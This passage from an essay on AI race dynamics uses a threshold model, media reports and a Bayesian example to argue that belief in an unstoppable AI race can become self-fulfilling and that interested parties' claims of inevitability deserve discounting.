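The two-state example showed that expecting a rival to race can be reason enough to race. With more participants, one participant's doubt can keep all of them from pausing. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the mechanism in 1978. In an invented example with five AI companies, the first will pause whatever the others do, the second will pause if at least one other has, the third if at least two have, and so on. All five end up pausing. Now suppose the first company reads that a pause is pointless and decides to wait until another company has paused. Then nobody pauses. The other four are as willing as before, but an outside observer would probably conclude that competition had made a pause impossible.

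Anthropic gave this kind of reasoning when it withdrew its pledge to pause. A visible commitment by whichever company is easiest to persuade could change the outcome.

The belief can also make a halt less feasible. If governments think nobody can enforce a halt, they won't train inspectors or track chips, and a halt will be unenforceable when they want one. In the yardstick's terms, P₁ rises because people assumed it was already high. Talk of a race can do similar damage abroad. Transformer reports that America's 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, came out during an AI conference in Shanghai. One Chinese participant said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is only one person's account, but it shows how talk of a race in each country could weaken advocates of restraint in the other.

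Expecting powerful AI does not always lead people to race to build it. In May 2023 Hinton and many other researchers signed a statement that compared the danger of AI to the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. Fisher and Severini note that within two weeks the UN Secretary-General cited the experts' warnings when proposing steps towards global governance of AI. The calls for a pause also came mostly from people who expected AI to become very powerful, as Mechanize's founders did, but who did not share the founders' belief that nobody could stop it. If Fisher and Severini are right about the pressure to be first, that pressure probably depends on both beliefs.

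### Who gains from the claim

Critics of the AI industry say that people who call advanced AI inevitable benefit from saying so. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of all-powerful AI fuels competition between nations, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating technology companies. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that treating AGI as destiny makes it seem more urgent than democratic governance, the environment or holding companies to account.

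Transformer gives examples of who benefits. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival depended on beating China to advanced AI, then started a fund that invests in chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

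These interests don't make the claim false. A surgeon who profits from an operation may still be right that the patient needs it. Aschenbrenner may have invested in what he already believed. Dismissing claims because the people making them have an interest would rule out almost everyone in the AI debate, including people on the other side. The investor Marc Andreessen accuses some who warn about AI of wanting regulations that keep out competitors, and Transformer itself discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which favours tighter export controls.

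When a speaker stands to gain from a claim, the fact that they make it is weaker evidence that it is true. Suppose a reader thinks the inevitability view is 50 percent likely to be true. If a company would assert the view 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent if it were false, hearing the company assert it should raise the reader's confidence only to 53 percent. Hearing it from an observer with nothing to gain, who would assert it 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent if it were false, should raise that confidence to 80 percent. This discount doesn't apply to the company's arguments, because the reader can check them. Mechanize's founders profit if people believe them, but that has no bearing on whether a robot can clean a room without a worker in it, or on whether states find decisive technologies impossible to refuse.
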